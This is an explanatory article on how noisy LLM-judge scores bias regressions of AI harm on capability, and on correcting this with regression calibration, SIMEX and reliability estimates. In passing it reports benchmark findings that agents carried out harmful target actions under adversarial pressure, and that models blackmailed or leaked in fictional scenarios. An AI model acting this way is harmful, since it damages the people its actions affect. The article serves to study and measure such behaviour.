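# Correcting for noisy LLM-judge scores in regressions of harm on capability: regression calibration and SIMEX

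## Regressing harm on capability scores given by a language model

A capability-to-harm regression relates the harm an AI system does to how capable the system is. An analyst collects a harm measure and a capability score for many AI models, or for many individual outputs, and fits a line through the points. The slope estimates how much harm rises or falls with each extra unit of capability. The capability score often comes from a second language model, called a large language model (LLM) judge, which the analyst prompts to grade the output. Judges make mistakes, and even purely random mistakes in the explanatory variable can distort the slope.

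Statisticians have two standard remedies for noisy scores. Regression calibration replaces each score with the expected true value given that score, and runs the regression as usual. SIMEX, short for simulation extrapolation, adds extra noise to the scores, measures how the slope changes, and extrapolates back to the slope that noise-free scores would have given. In their textbook form, both methods assume that the error is unrelated to anything else in the regression. Whether an LLM judge's errors meet this condition has to be checked empirically, and the answer depends a good deal on which grader scored which variable.

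### Why researchers run these regressions

One reason to regress harm on capability comes from policy. The safety frameworks of the leading AI companies set thresholds on what a model can do. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object that these thresholds cover only the source of the risk, not the risk itself. They want more useful claims, such as that a model scoring above some mark on a benchmark implies, with 90% confidence, more than $1 billion in expected annual damage. Data on realised harm are scarce, so they use expert estimates to link benchmark scores to damage. A regression of harm on capability estimates a similar link from test results, using harmful behaviour in a controlled setting as a proxy for damage in dollars.

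Other researchers want to know whether models automatically become safer as they become more capable. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, with their resistance to attack. The R² is 0.097, so capability accounts for about a tenth of the variation in resistance between models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) also uses a capability score as a control, to test whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general knowledge.

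A script can mark GPQA because it has an answer key, but much of what models now produce, such as travel plans, news articles and personal advice, can't be marked by matching strings. Expert graders are slow and expensive, so the analyst writes a rubric and has an LLM judge apply it. The UK AI Security Institute does this for laboratory protocols. Its judge scores each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means that the protocol lacks an essential component. The institute has also checked a selection of protocols in a real laboratory.

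The notation is short. Y is the harm outcome, such as the rate of harmful actions or a severity score. X is true quality, the capability or output quality that the analyst wants the judge to measure. W is the judged score, the number the judge actually gives. The regression of interest is

Y = α + βX + γZ + ε,

where Z stands for any other covariates, such as the type of task, and ε for the part of harm that X and Z leave unexplained. The analyst does not have X, so she regresses Y on W and Z and obtains the naive slope in place of β. The judge's error is U = W − X. Many published studies report a correlation r and no slope. With a single covariate the slope is r times the standard deviation of Y divided by that of W, so errors in W trouble both numbers.

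### Single responses and whole models

Analysts run these regressions on either individual responses or whole models. In a response-level regression, each row is one output, with its own judged quality and harm score. In a model-level regression, each row is one AI model, with scores averaged over many outputs or taken from separate tests. The response-level slope measures how harm varies with output quality, which can be estimated even within a single model, and it can differ from the model-level slope, which measures how harm varies with capability across models.

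The choice also decides which judge errors survive. Write the score of response i from model j as

W_ij = X_ij + b_j + e_ij,

where e_ij is random noise on that one grading and b_j is a fixed tilt in how the judge treats model j. Averaging over n responses divides the standard deviation of the noise by √n. With 400 responses per model, noise of a full point on each grading shrinks to 0.05 of a point. The tilt b_j stays exactly as large as it was, however many responses the judge grades. Random noise is therefore mainly a problem for response-level regressions, and favouritism towards particular models is mainly a problem for model-level ones.

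Figures from Wang and colleagues support the first half of that claim. Across five of their test scores, the worst-case standard error for a single model was 13–25% of the standard deviation between models. Squaring those ratios gives sampling noise of about 2–6% of the between-model variance, which is too little to flatten a slope much.

Model-level regressions have small samples. Wang and colleagues calculate that a panel of 18 models has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its true size is about 0.62 or more. Two safety benchmarks correlated at −0.64 across their first seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but at +0.02 once the panel had grown to 18. A quarter of random seven-model subsets of that panel had a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value. Response-level regressions have far more rows, but outputs from one model resemble each other, so treating them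 as independent overstates the precision of the estimates.

### Who graded capability and who graded harm

*Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) provides the clearest example of a capability score given by an LLM judge. Its benchmark, BAD-ACTS, places teams of language-model agents in five simulated settings, including travel planning, financial journalism and software development, and records how often the agents carry out one of 238 harmful target actions. An LLM judge measured capability by rating the quality of what each model's agents produced, such as a travel plan, an article or code. A rule-based check measured harm by searching the agents' tool calls for the target action. Harm rose with capability, and Nöther and colleagues call the trend clear.

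In the main results, too, the larger model in a family takes harmful actions more often than the smaller one. The rate rises from 0.676 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama to 0.817 for the 70-billion-parameter one, and from 0.624 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.755 for GPT-4.1. But there are only eight models, and Qwen3, a reasoning model, has the lowest rate at 0.401. Given the accidental result with seven models above, a trend across eight deserves some caution.

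Nöther and colleagues had a good reason not to use an LLM judge to grade harm. On 100 randomly sampled runs, the rule-based check agreed with human evaluation 98% of the time, while an LLM judge agreed 80% of the time. The judge tended to reject harmful actions that departed from the exact wording of the target and, in the debate setting, to count mere attempts as successes. These figures cover only the grading of harm and don't include an error rate for the quality ratings on the other axis, but they are a fair reason to measure one.

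*HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) used one judge to score both capability and harm. The benchmark consists of 400 requests for advice, written from the point of view of people whose circumstances, such as statelessness or bonded labour, close off the usual options. Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash scored the answers of 15 models from 1 to 5 on several dimensions. One of these, Capability, follows the economist Amartya Sen's use of the word and measures whether the person can actually do what the model recommends. It is therefore a measure of the quality of the advice, not of the model's general ability. Gemini also scored physical and social harm, with higher scores meaning safer advice.

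Iranmanesh and colleagues conclude that greater capability brings little improvement in safety. From Claude-Sonnet-4.6 to Claude-Opus-4.8, Capability rises by 0.71 points and the safety average falls by 0.09. From Gemini-3-Flash to Gemini-3.1-Pro, Capability rises by 0.61 and safety by 0.11. The conclusion holds within those two families but not across all 15 models, where the published averages for Capability and safety correlate at about 0.92 and a fitted line gains nearly half a point of safety for each point of Capability. Much of this relationship comes from four weak models at the bottom of both scales. Without them, the correlation is about 0.65 and the slope roughly halves.

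It is hard to say how much of the 0.92 comes from the models and how much from the judge. On a subset of responses, the judge agreed well with annotators from the regions concerned (Cohen's κ of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and a second judge, GPT-5.5, agreed closely with the first on another check. Iranmanesh and colleagues also had the judge score harm against the full hidden circumstances and anchor Capability to constraints it could quote from the request. These measures don't rule out errors that push both scores in the same direction. The judge, Gemini-3.5-Flash, is also one of the 15 models it graded.

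*HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to score harm but not capability. Ma and colleagues collected more than 80,000 harmful texts from 23 models. Their harmfulness score is the average of two numbers: the output of StrongREJECT, an automated scorer that runs from 0 to 1, and the share of pairwise comparisons in which GPT-4o-mini picked a model's text as the more harmful. They measure capability by the model's Elo rating on LMArena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers. They also measure a second outcome, the diversity of the harmful texts, using word overlap, embeddings and topic counts, without a judge.

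Capability correlates with harmfulness at r = 0.35 (p = 0.149) and with diversity at r = 0.55 (p = 0.018). Those p values fit a sample of about 18 models, not 23. Ma and colleagues write that both harmfulness and diversity grow with capability, but only the correlation with diversity is significant at the 5% level. The harmfulness score is also unreliable as an outcome, since its two halves correlate at only 0.41. And if GPT-4o-mini tends to choose the more fluent of two texts when asked which is more harmful, the error in the harmfulness score rises with capability and biases the slope upward.

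Two further studies measure capability without an LLM judge. *StereoTales* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.49 across 21 models between LMArena ratings and the number of harmful stereotyped associations a model produces. Model size made no detectable difference. Wang and colleagues combined scores on GPQA and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, and compared the result with how well models avoided blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios. More capable models did worse, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models, but this weakened to −0.16 across 40.

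Taken at face value, most of these results suggest that more capable models tend to do modestly more harm, while HearsayBench suggests a much stronger relation. But noise in the scores can make a strong relation look modest. If the same judge scores both capability and harm, it can also produce a large correlation by making the same mistake in both scores. We need to name these kinds of error to tell their effects apart.

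### Kinds of error in a judged score

| Error | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | W = X + U, where U has mean zero and is independent of X, Y and Z | Over five gradings of an answer worth 7, the judge gives 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8 |
| Berkson | X = W + U, where U has mean zero and is independent of W | The analyst enters a model's average quality for each of its answers, and the real answers scatter around it |
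| Quality-dependent | The average of U changes with X | Answers worth 2 get a 4; answers worth 8 get an 8 |
| Model-dependent | At equal X, the average of U differs between graded models | Of two equally good plans, the one from the judge's own model family gets an extra point |
| Differential | Once X and Z are known, W still carries information about Y | The judge takes two points off a competent plan because it contains a harmful step |
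| Shared | The errors in W and in the harm measure have a common part | One judge underrates the quality of short answers and overrates their harm |

Classical error scatters the scores around the true capability and flattens the naive slope. Under Berkson error, the true capability X scatters around the score W, so X = W + U, with U unrelated to W. Substituting this into the regression gives Y = α + βW + γZ + (βU + ε). U joins the residual, and if it is also unrelated to Z, the slope on W is still β, though the estimate is less precise.

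Error in a judge's scores is differential if, among answers of equal quality, the score varies with harm. Error can depend on quality without being differential. For example, a judge that scores every 2 as a 4 and every 8 as an 8 makes errors that depend on X. But harmful and harmless answers worth 2 all receive a 4, so an analyst who already knew X would learn nothing more about Y from W. A correction with good information on how W relates to X can often handle a judge that is generous to weak answers, but handling a judge whose quality scores react to the harm itself requires more than that information.

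Model-dependent error can be differential or nondifferential. Suppose a judge adds half a point to everything from one developer, and that developer also trains its models harder against harmful requests. At equal true quality, a higher W then makes it more likely that the model came from that developer, and so predicts less harm, which makes the error differential. If Z includes an indicator for the developer, W adds no information about who made the model, and the error becomes nondifferential. This scenario is realistic, since Wang and colleagues still found sizeable differences in safety between developers after adjusting for capability, with effect sizes (ε², on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.34 for the misalignment scenarios and 0.57 for resistance to jailbreaks. A regression with one row per model has room for only a limited number of indicators, because an indicator for each model would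 leave no data for estimating the slope on capability.

Error is differential when the score W helps predict the harm measure Y even after accounting for true quality. This can happen when the same judge's mistakes enter both W and Y, because Y is harm as recorded, including any mistakes. BAD-ACTS avoids this problem by grading harm with rules. The error in its quality scores could still be differential if the judge rated runs in which the harmful action had already spoiled the plan.

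### Whether anyone has corrected the slope

A search found no published study of the effect of capability on harm that applies regression calibration or SIMEX, though one may exist. Wang and colleagues do list among their limitations that error in the capability measure can weaken their adjusted correlations. Outside safety research, Ivey, Field and Xiao (2026), in *What Makes a Good Response?*, checked an LLM judge against human ratings of 100 interview excerpts. They then regressed one of the judge's scores, how much an answer contributes to a study's findings, on ten features of the answer, seven of them graded by the same judge.

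The nearest thing to either correction in safety research is a robustness check in *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a benchmark of safety across countries. It randomly flips the judge's labels 1,000 times, at the observed rates of grader disagreement and at higher rates. Model rankings barely moved (the average rank correlation with the original stayed between 0.933 and 0.975), and a headline correlation of −0.810 became −0.806 on average. The check resembles the first half of SIMEX because it adds noise, but it doesn't extrapolate back to zero noise. It therefore shows how much additional noise would shift the result, but not how much the noise already in the labels has shifted it. The paper acknowledges that the check also cannot rule out systematic bias in the judge.

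Designs like HearsayBench's face a further obstacle because a judge supplies both the covariate and the outcome. *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026) reports that work on SIMEX with errors in several variables is very limited. The analyst would have to simulate the errors jointly, and it is unclear how much of their correlation the simulation needs to reproduce.

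## How random grading error flattens the slope

Even when a judge's errors are purely classical, regressing harm on its scores gives a slope that is too close to zero. The slope shrinks by a factor that depends only on the fraction of the variation in the scores that is noise.

### Deriving the attenuation factor

With a single covariate, the least-squares slope is the covariance of Y and W divided by the variance of W. Carroll and Ruppert (2002), in course notes on measurement error, work out both parts for W = X + U. The numerator is

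Cov(Y, W) = Cov(Y, X) + Cov(Y, U) = β Var(X),

because classical error has no covariance with Y. The denominator is

Var(W) = Var(X) + Var(U),

because classical error has no covariance with X either. In a large sample the naive slope therefore settles at

λβ, where λ = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(U)).

The regression slope is the covariance between capability scores and harm, divided by the variance of the capability scores. Random grading error in the capability scores doesn't change the covariance on average, but it increases the variance. This multiplies the slope by an attenuation factor λ between 0 and 1, so the slope shrinks toward zero but keeps its sign.

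In an invented set of responses, true quality has variance 1 and harm rises by 0.5 for each unit of quality. The judge's error has variance 0.5, so λ is 1/1.5, or 0.667, and the naive slope is 0.333, a third smaller than the true slope. The part of harm that quality doesn't explain has variance 0.75, so harm also has variance 1 and its true correlation with quality is 0.5.

The slope shrinks because a high score is partly quality and partly luck. If quality and error both follow normal distributions, responses that score 1.5 points above average are, on average, only 1 point above average in true quality, so they do 0.5 more harm than average. The estimated slope is therefore 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.333.

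The naive slope underestimates how much harm changes when true quality rises by one point, which is usually what the analyst wants to know. It is still correct for predicting how much more harm to expect from a response that the same judge scores one point higher, as long as the new responses resemble the old ones.

λ is not a property of the judge alone, because Var(X) depends on which responses the judge grades. If the analyst keeps only responses from the strongest models, the variance of quality might fall to 0.25. The same judge, making the same errors, would then have a λ of 0.333, and the naive slope would drop to 0.167. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) gives a similar warning about a common reliability coefficient. In its example the coefficient is 0.52, but a scorer that made no errors would have received the same value on those responses.

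Some real judges are about as noisy as the invented one. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small and fairly old OpenAI models graded answers to 29 questions over 50 trials. Differences between questions accounted for 55.3% of the variance in scores, and variation between repeated gradings accounted for the other 44.7%. A λ of 0.553 would turn a true slope of 0.5 into 0.277. The reliability of a single score was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. These figures include only noise that changes from one grading to the next, so a mistake the judge repeats every time is counted as a real difference in quality.

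### Noise in the harm score

Random error in the outcome does not bias the slope. If the recorded harm is Y + V, the regression becomes

Y + V = α + βX + (ε + V),

and V simply joins the residual. The slope is still β, with a larger standard error.

Hutcheon, Chiolero and Hanley (2010), in *Random measurement error and regression dilution bias*, compare error in the predictor with error in the outcome, using four hypothetical patients whose blood pressure perfectly predicts the mass of the heart's left ventricle, with a slope of 1.00. Errors of ±10 mm Hg in blood pressure cut the slope to 0.71, and errors of ±20 cut it to 0.38. Errors of the same size in ventricular mass leave the slope at 1.00, though its standard error rises from 0 to 0.45 and then 0.89. Noise in the predictor spreads the points horizontally but not vertically, so the best-fitting line flattens.

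Gelman (2024), in *simulation to understand measurement error in regression*, suggested that noise in x weakens the relationship by changing the order of the points. He conceded that this intuition was strained after a reader pointed out that noise in y reorders them too. His simulation is more convincing. It uses 1,000 points, with a true slope of 0.3 and x spread evenly from 0 to 10. He adds noise with a standard deviation of 4 to x, and the formula gives a λ of 0.34 and a slope of about 0.10.

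The reassuring result for Y depends on the harm scale being right on average. Nab, van Smeden and colleagues (2021) show in *mecor* that if the recorded outcome is θ₀ + θ₁Y plus noise, the estimated slope is θ₁ times the true slope. If a grader compresses harm ratings to 80% of their true range, a slope of 0.5 becomes 0.4.

Yes-or-no harm labels always have a version of this problem, because a mistake can only turn a yes into a no or a no into a yes. If a grader mislabels harmful and harmless runs at the same rate e, every measured difference in harm rates is 1 − 2e times the true difference. If the error rates were equal in both directions, the LLM judge's 20% error rate in BAD-ACTS would have cut the slope of the harm rate to 60% of its true size, and the rule-based check's 2% would have cut it to 96%.

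### Larger samples and weaker correlations

More data can't correct the flattened slope. In the running example, the true slope is 0.5. A typical 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.54 with 50 responses, but with 10,000 it narrows to between 0.32 and 0.35 and no longer includes the true slope.

van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, list five myths about measurement error, and the first is that a large sample compensates for it. A larger sample can restore lost precision, they write, though with a very unreliable measure this may take 50 times as much data or more. The bias remains. Noise can also hide the shape of a relationship. In one of their simulations it obscures a clear curve, and it could equally blur a threshold above which harm starts to climb.

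Correlations suffer from noise on both sides. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that is true variance, which for W is λ. If the two errors are independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of W × reliability of the harm score).

In the running example, the correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.41. If the harm score has a reliability of 0.8, the correlation falls further, to 0.37, while the naive slope stays at 0.333. Two studies that use the same capability scores can therefore report different correlations just because one measured harm more reliably.

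The same rule limits how well a judge can appear to agree with people. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) audits LLM judges against workers' ratings, averaged by occupation. Splitting the raters in half at random gave two sets of averages that correlated at only 0.049, which implies a reliability of about 0.093 for the full set. Even a judge with no errors would correlate with the workers at no more than about √0.093, or 0.30. The paper stresses that this ceiling depends on the classical assumptions. Still, a low correlation with human ratings may come as much from noise in those ratings as from the judge's errors.

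### Adding an accurate covariate

Suppose the analyst adds a predictor she knows exactly, the release date of the model that wrote each response. Newer models tend to be more capable, so let release date, scaled to variance 1, have a correlation of 0.8 with true quality. Suppose also that release date has no effect of its own on harm.

Controlling for release date makes the attenuation worse. The date already accounts for 64% of the variance in quality, which leaves 0.36, but the noise in the scores still has variance 0.5. Carroll and Ruppert give the new factor as

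λ₁ = Var(X | Z) / (Var(X | Z) + Var(U)) = 0.36 / 0.86 ≈ 0.42,

where Var(X | Z) is the variance in quality that release date leaves unexplained. The slope on the judged score falls from 0.333 to 0.21.

Part of the missing effect turns up on release date. Its coefficient tends to

γ + (1 − λ₁)βδ,

where γ is its true effect and δ is the slope from regressing quality on release date, here 0.8. With γ = 0, the coefficient is 0.58 × 0.5 × 0.8, or about 0.23. Release date now looks slightly more important than capability, though it does nothing. Because the judge's score is noisy, release date helps to predict true quality, and least squares gives it credit for that. The sign can also come out wrong. If newer models did 0.1 less harm per unit of release date at equal capability, perhaps because of better safety training, the regression would show them doing 0.13 more.

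Brunner and Austin (2009), in *Inflation of Type I error rate in multiple regression*, simulated 75 million data sets to see how often a covariate with no effect passes a significance test. In one set of conditions, two covariates each had a reliability of 0.90, and their true values had a correlation of 0.8. The first explained a quarter of the variance in the outcome, as quality does in the running example, and the second had no effect. The second was still significant at the 5% level in 9% of samples of 50, 25% of samples of 250 and 74% of samples of 1,000. In the running example, where the judge is much noisier, release date would be significant about half the time with only 100 independent responses.

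This mistake affected the public debate over Head Start, an American preschool programme. Early evaluations found that children in its summer version did worse on a test than children who had not attended, even after controlling for socioeconomic status. Critics replied that the studies had measured socioeconomic status with error and so had not fully controlled for it. According to Brunner and Austin, later analyses that allowed for the error ruled out any harmful effect.

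Comparisons between AI developers that adjust for capability, like those of Wang and colleagues, carry the same risk. Suppose one developer's responses are one unit better on average, and quality has variance 1 within each developer. With the running example's judge, the adjusted comparison would show a 0.17 difference in harm even if the two developers were equally safe at equal capability.

When several covariates are noisy, each one's coefficient can include part of the others' effects. The National Cancer Institute's *Measurement Error*, a primer for nutrition researchers, says that estimates may then be too large or too small, with little pattern.

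### Yes-or-no outcomes

If the harm measure records only yes or no for each response, analysts usually fit a logistic regression, where β is the change in the log-odds of harm per unit of quality. In this model, the naive slope is only approximately λβ. According to the National Cancer Institute, the approximation is good when β is not too large and the outcome is rare.

The reason is that responses with the same score still differ in true quality. The fitted curve averages over those differences, and an average of S-shaped curves is flatter than the curves themselves. If quality and error follow normal distributions, the naive slope is approximately

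λβ / √(1 + β² Var(X | W) / 2.9),

where Var(X | W) is the variance of quality among responses with the same score, 0.333 in the running example. For a true slope of 0.5, the extra term hardly matters, and the naive slope is 0.329 where λβ is 0.333. For a true slope of 2, the naive slope is about 1.10 where λβ is 1.33, and dividing by λ recovers only 1.65. When harm is rare, the lower part of the S is close to an exponential curve, and the extra flattening largely disappears. Harm was not rare in BAD-ACTS, so there the approximation would depend on a modest slope.

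Random measurement error also flattens slopes in survival models. Hutcheon and colleagues cite a study of home blood pressure in which each extra mm Hg multiplied the risk of cardiovascular disease by 1.020 when researchers used one reading, and by 1.035 when they averaged eight. On the log scale, the single-reading slope was 58% of the eight-reading slope.

### Testing for a zero slope

Classical error in the capability score can't create a relationship between capability and harm, because λβ is zero if and only if β is zero. The usual test of a zero slope therefore keeps its 5% false-positive rate. Carroll and Ruppert note that this also holds for the slope on W when the regression includes accurately measured covariates, although the tests on those covariates are generally invalid.

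Random grading error also reduces statistical power. By the National Cancer Institute's rule of thumb, classical error multiplies the effective sample size by λ. In the running example, an analyst would need about 29 responses for an 80% chance of detecting the relationship if the measurements were perfect, and about 45 with the judge's scores.

Correcting the slope does not restore this power. With 50 responses, the naive slope of 0.333 has a standard error of 0.105. If the analyst knows λ and divides both numbers by it, she gets a slope of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.158. The ratio of slope to standard error is 3.16 either way, and the confidence interval widens from 0.13–0.54 to 0.19–0.81. If she has to estimate λ, the interval is wider still. Ivey and colleagues used SIMEX to check their regression of interview quality and found that some features were no longer significant afterwards,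 though relevance to the research question was still by far the strongest predictor.

### When error exaggerates an effect

When a regression includes several judge-graded features, noise in one can inflate the coefficient of another. Researchers often assume instead that measurement error makes their estimates conservative, and Ivey and colleagues describe the risk to their own coefficients as bias towards zero. Van Smeden and colleagues list the belief that error always leads to underestimates as their second myth. Brakenhoff, van Smeden and colleagues (2018), in *Random measurement error*, found bias in both directions when they examined three studies of cardiovascular risk factors, with random error in the exposure, a confounder or both.

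Even with one covariate and classical error, attenuation holds only on average. In samples of 18 models from the running example, roughly one naive slope in six would exceed the true value of 0.5. Selective reporting makes such overestimates more common in published results. A correlation across 18 models has to reach about 0.47 to be significant at the 5% level, but the noisy scores give a correlation of 0.41 on average. If researchers publish only significant results, every correlation they publish will be above that average, and many will be above the true 0.5.

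Errors that are not classical can bias the slope in either direction. Hiding the harm outcome from the judge does not guarantee that its errors are nondifferential. Van Smeden and colleagues list the belief that it does as their third myth, and give the example of people with a strong family history of a disease, who may report that history more accurately and are also more likely to fall ill later.

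Cutting a continuous score into categories can create differential error where there was none, and keeping the score continuous avoids this problem. Suppose an analyst labels every response scoring 5 or more as competent. Among responses whose true score is at least 5, those the judge scores below 5 will mostly have true scores just above the cutoff. If harm rises with quality, these borderline responses also do less harm than the rest of the truly competent group, so the label based on the judge's score carries information about harm beyond the true category.

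## Measuring the size of the judge's error

Regression calibration and SIMEX both need an estimate of Var(U), the variance of the judge's error, which can't be estimated from a single score per response. In the running example, the analyst sees scores with a variance of 1.5 and a slope of 0.333. Those numbers could result from a perfect judge and a true slope of 0.333 or from a noisy judge and a true slope of 0.5. To tell which, she needs a second measurement of the same responses, which could come from another run of the judge, a different judge or a person.

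These sources give different answers because they pick up different parts of the error. Write the error on run t of response i from model j as

U_ijt = b_j + d_ij + r_ijt.

As before, b_j is the judge's tilt for or against model j. The term d_ij is a mistake about this response that the judge makes on every run, and r_ijt is noise that changes from run to run. Suppose a travel plan is worth 7, and five runs of the judge score it 5, 5, 6, 5 and 5. The runs barely differ, but their average is 5.2, and more runs won't remove the 1.8-point error.

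| Second measurement | Error it reveals | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Another run of the same judge | Run-to-run noise | Everything the judge gets wrong every time |
| The same judge with a reworded prompt | Noise, plus mistakes that depend on the wording | Mistakes the judge makes under any wording |
| A different judge | Noise, plus mistakes on which the judges differ | Mistakes the judges share |
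| A human grade | Noise, repeated mistakes and tilts towards models | Mistakes the judge shares with people |

### Repeated runs of one judge

To measure run-to-run noise, the analyst has the judge grade each response several times, computes the variance of each response's scores, and averages those variances. With two runs per response, that average equals half the mean squared difference between the runs. An intraclass correlation (ICC) is then the share of the variance in single scores that remains after subtracting the noise. The reliabilities of 0.58 and 0.77 in *The Coin Flip Judge?* are ICCs of this kind.

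Such an ICC counts repeated mistakes as true quality, so it equals λ only if the judge never repeats a mistake. Otherwise, the ICC is too high and the correction is too small.

The result also depends on settings that have little to do with accuracy. Temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, cite earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1. An analyst who sets the temperature to 0 will measure almost no error, and her correction will do almost nothing, even if the judge is wrong about many responses. In a pilot for *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, a judge scored 20 responses twice and gave exactly the same scores both times, which implies perfect reliability.

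Caching can produce the same illusion. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that 99.8% of his repeated gradings were initially copies of the first, because the service running the models had stored its earlier replies and returned them. The run-to-run noise came out as zero until he noticed the matching response identifiers.

The noise may also be larger for some responses than others. *How Replicates Can Inform Potential Users of a Measurement Procedure*, a guide for medical researchers, suggests modelling the logarithm of the noise's standard deviation as a function of the subject's characteristics. For an LLM judge, these might be the response's length or topic.

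### What ten runs are worth

Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's errors on two runs of the same response. It equals the share of the error variance that comes from repeated mistakes, so the average of k runs has error variance

Var(U) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k].

If the errors were independent, the average would have error variance Var(U)/k. The k runs are therefore worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent runs. Ten runs at a ρ of 0.95 are worth 10/9.55, or about 1.05. However many runs the analyst adds, they can never be worth more than 1/ρ, which is also about 1.05.

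Suppose ρ is 0.95 in the running example, where the judge's error has variance 0.5. Repeated runs show only 5% of that variance, or 0.025. The analyst therefore estimates λ as 1.475/1.5, or 0.983, and corrects the slope from 0.333 to only 0.339, when the true slope is 0.5. Averaging ten runs before fitting the regression raises the naive slope only to 0.338, compared with 0.476 if the errors were independent.

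Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found correlations this high in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. They formed juries by running one judge several times at temperature 0.7 and taking a majority vote. On LLMBar, a set of 419 adversarial comparisons between two answers, the errors of votes within a jury had a ρ of 0.944 to 0.972 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models. Five votes were therefore equivalent to 1.02 to 1.05 independent votes from a Qwen3 judge, and 1.3 to 1.4 from a MiniMax judge.

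The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. If its votes had been independent, a five-vote majority would have been right only 43% of the time, because taking a majority of independent votes lowers accuracy when each vote is usually wrong. Across all the single-model juries on LLMBar, the median error in predicted accuracy was 0.078 when the predictions assumed independence and 0.008 when they allowed for ρ.

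These correlations are for right and wrong verdicts, and scores on a ten-point scale may vary more from run to run. The correlations also differ a great deal between judges and tasks. But the analyst can't estimate ρ for her own judge from repeated runs alone, because she has to know which scores were wrong before she can correlate the errors.

### Estimating error rates from repeated verdicts

Latent class models are meant to avoid this problem for yes-or-no verdicts. They treat the true label as unknown and estimate the judge's error rates from the pattern of its repeated verdicts. The usual version assumes that repeated verdicts on the same item are independent given its true label, so the number of yes verdicts follows a mixture of two binomial distributions, one for items whose true label is yes and one for items whose true label is no.

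*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2026) tested this assumption on 52,500 judgments. Seven open-weight models each judged ten times per item whether an answer to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer, and the researchers compared the verdicts with human labels. On 150 of the 250 items, which were split almost evenly between correct and incorrect answers, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

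With correlations that high, most items get either ten yes verdicts or none. Under the binomial model, a judge would almost never accept a wrong answer ten times in a row by chance, so the model classifies an answer with ten yes verdicts as right. It therefore treats consistent errors as correct verdicts, and it underestimated the judge's total error rate (the false-acceptance rate plus the false-rejection rate) in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and data set, by a median of 0.31. Its 95% intervals for the false-acceptance rate never contained the value computed from the human labels.

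Zhang and Martinez replace each binomial distribution with a beta-binomial one. Each item now has its own probability of a yes verdict, drawn from a beta distribution whose spread depends on ρ. When ρ is high, most of these probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so ten identical verdicts are no longer strong evidence that the judge is right. On the balanced data, the model's intervals for the false-acceptance rate contained the human-label value 90% of the time. But their average width was 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they often did little to narrow down the rate.

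The model also works worst for the most consistent judges. In simulations with ten verdicts per item and a true total error rate of 0.25, its estimates were too low by 0.016 when ρ was 0.5, by 0.10 when it was 0.75 and by 0.19 when it was 0.9. For a judge as repetitive as the Qwen3 juries, the model would miss most of the error. If ρ is 1, every run gives the same verdict, so more runs cannot help identify the error rates.

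### Consistent judges with large biases

High test-retest reliability, meaning that a judge agrees with itself across repeated runs, is weak evidence that the judge is unbiased. Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges and measured both reliability and position bias. Position bias is how far the win rate of the answer shown first departs from one half when the judge sees every pair in both orders.

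Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 and a position bias of 0.192, so the first answer's win rate was about 0.69 or 0.31 instead of 0.50. On JudgeBench, a test with objectively correct answers, its chance-corrected agreement with the labels was only 0.289. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125. Only these two of the 16 judges with both measurements combined high reliability with substantial position bias. Other highly repeatable judges had almost no position bias, so test-retest reliability doesn't distinguish the two groups. An analyst who used 0.992 as λ would raise her slope by less than 1%.

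### Several judges

Scores from different judges reveal more of the error, because one judge may avoid a mistake that another makes every time. The usual model for the score that judge l gives response i, which *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* sets out for raters in general, is

W_il = μ + s_i + c_l + e_il.

Here s_i is the part of the score that the judges agree on, c_l is the overall leniency of judge l, and e_il is the remaining disagreement. Two different ICCs follow from it:

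consistency, or ICC(3,1) = Var(s) / (Var(s) + Var(e))

absolute agreement, or ICC(2,1) = Var(s) / (Var(s) + Var(c) + Var(e)).

If one judge grades every response, its leniency only shifts the intercept of the regression, so the analyst should use the consistency form of the intraclass correlation (ICC). If several judges split the responses, differences in their leniency add noise to the scores, and she needs the absolute-agreement form. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both. A consistency value well above the agreement value shows that some raters are systematically more generous. In that case, the simpler one-way ICC is misleading because it ignores who gave which score.

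Both ICCs count anything the judges agree on as true quality, including their shared mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people per item. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

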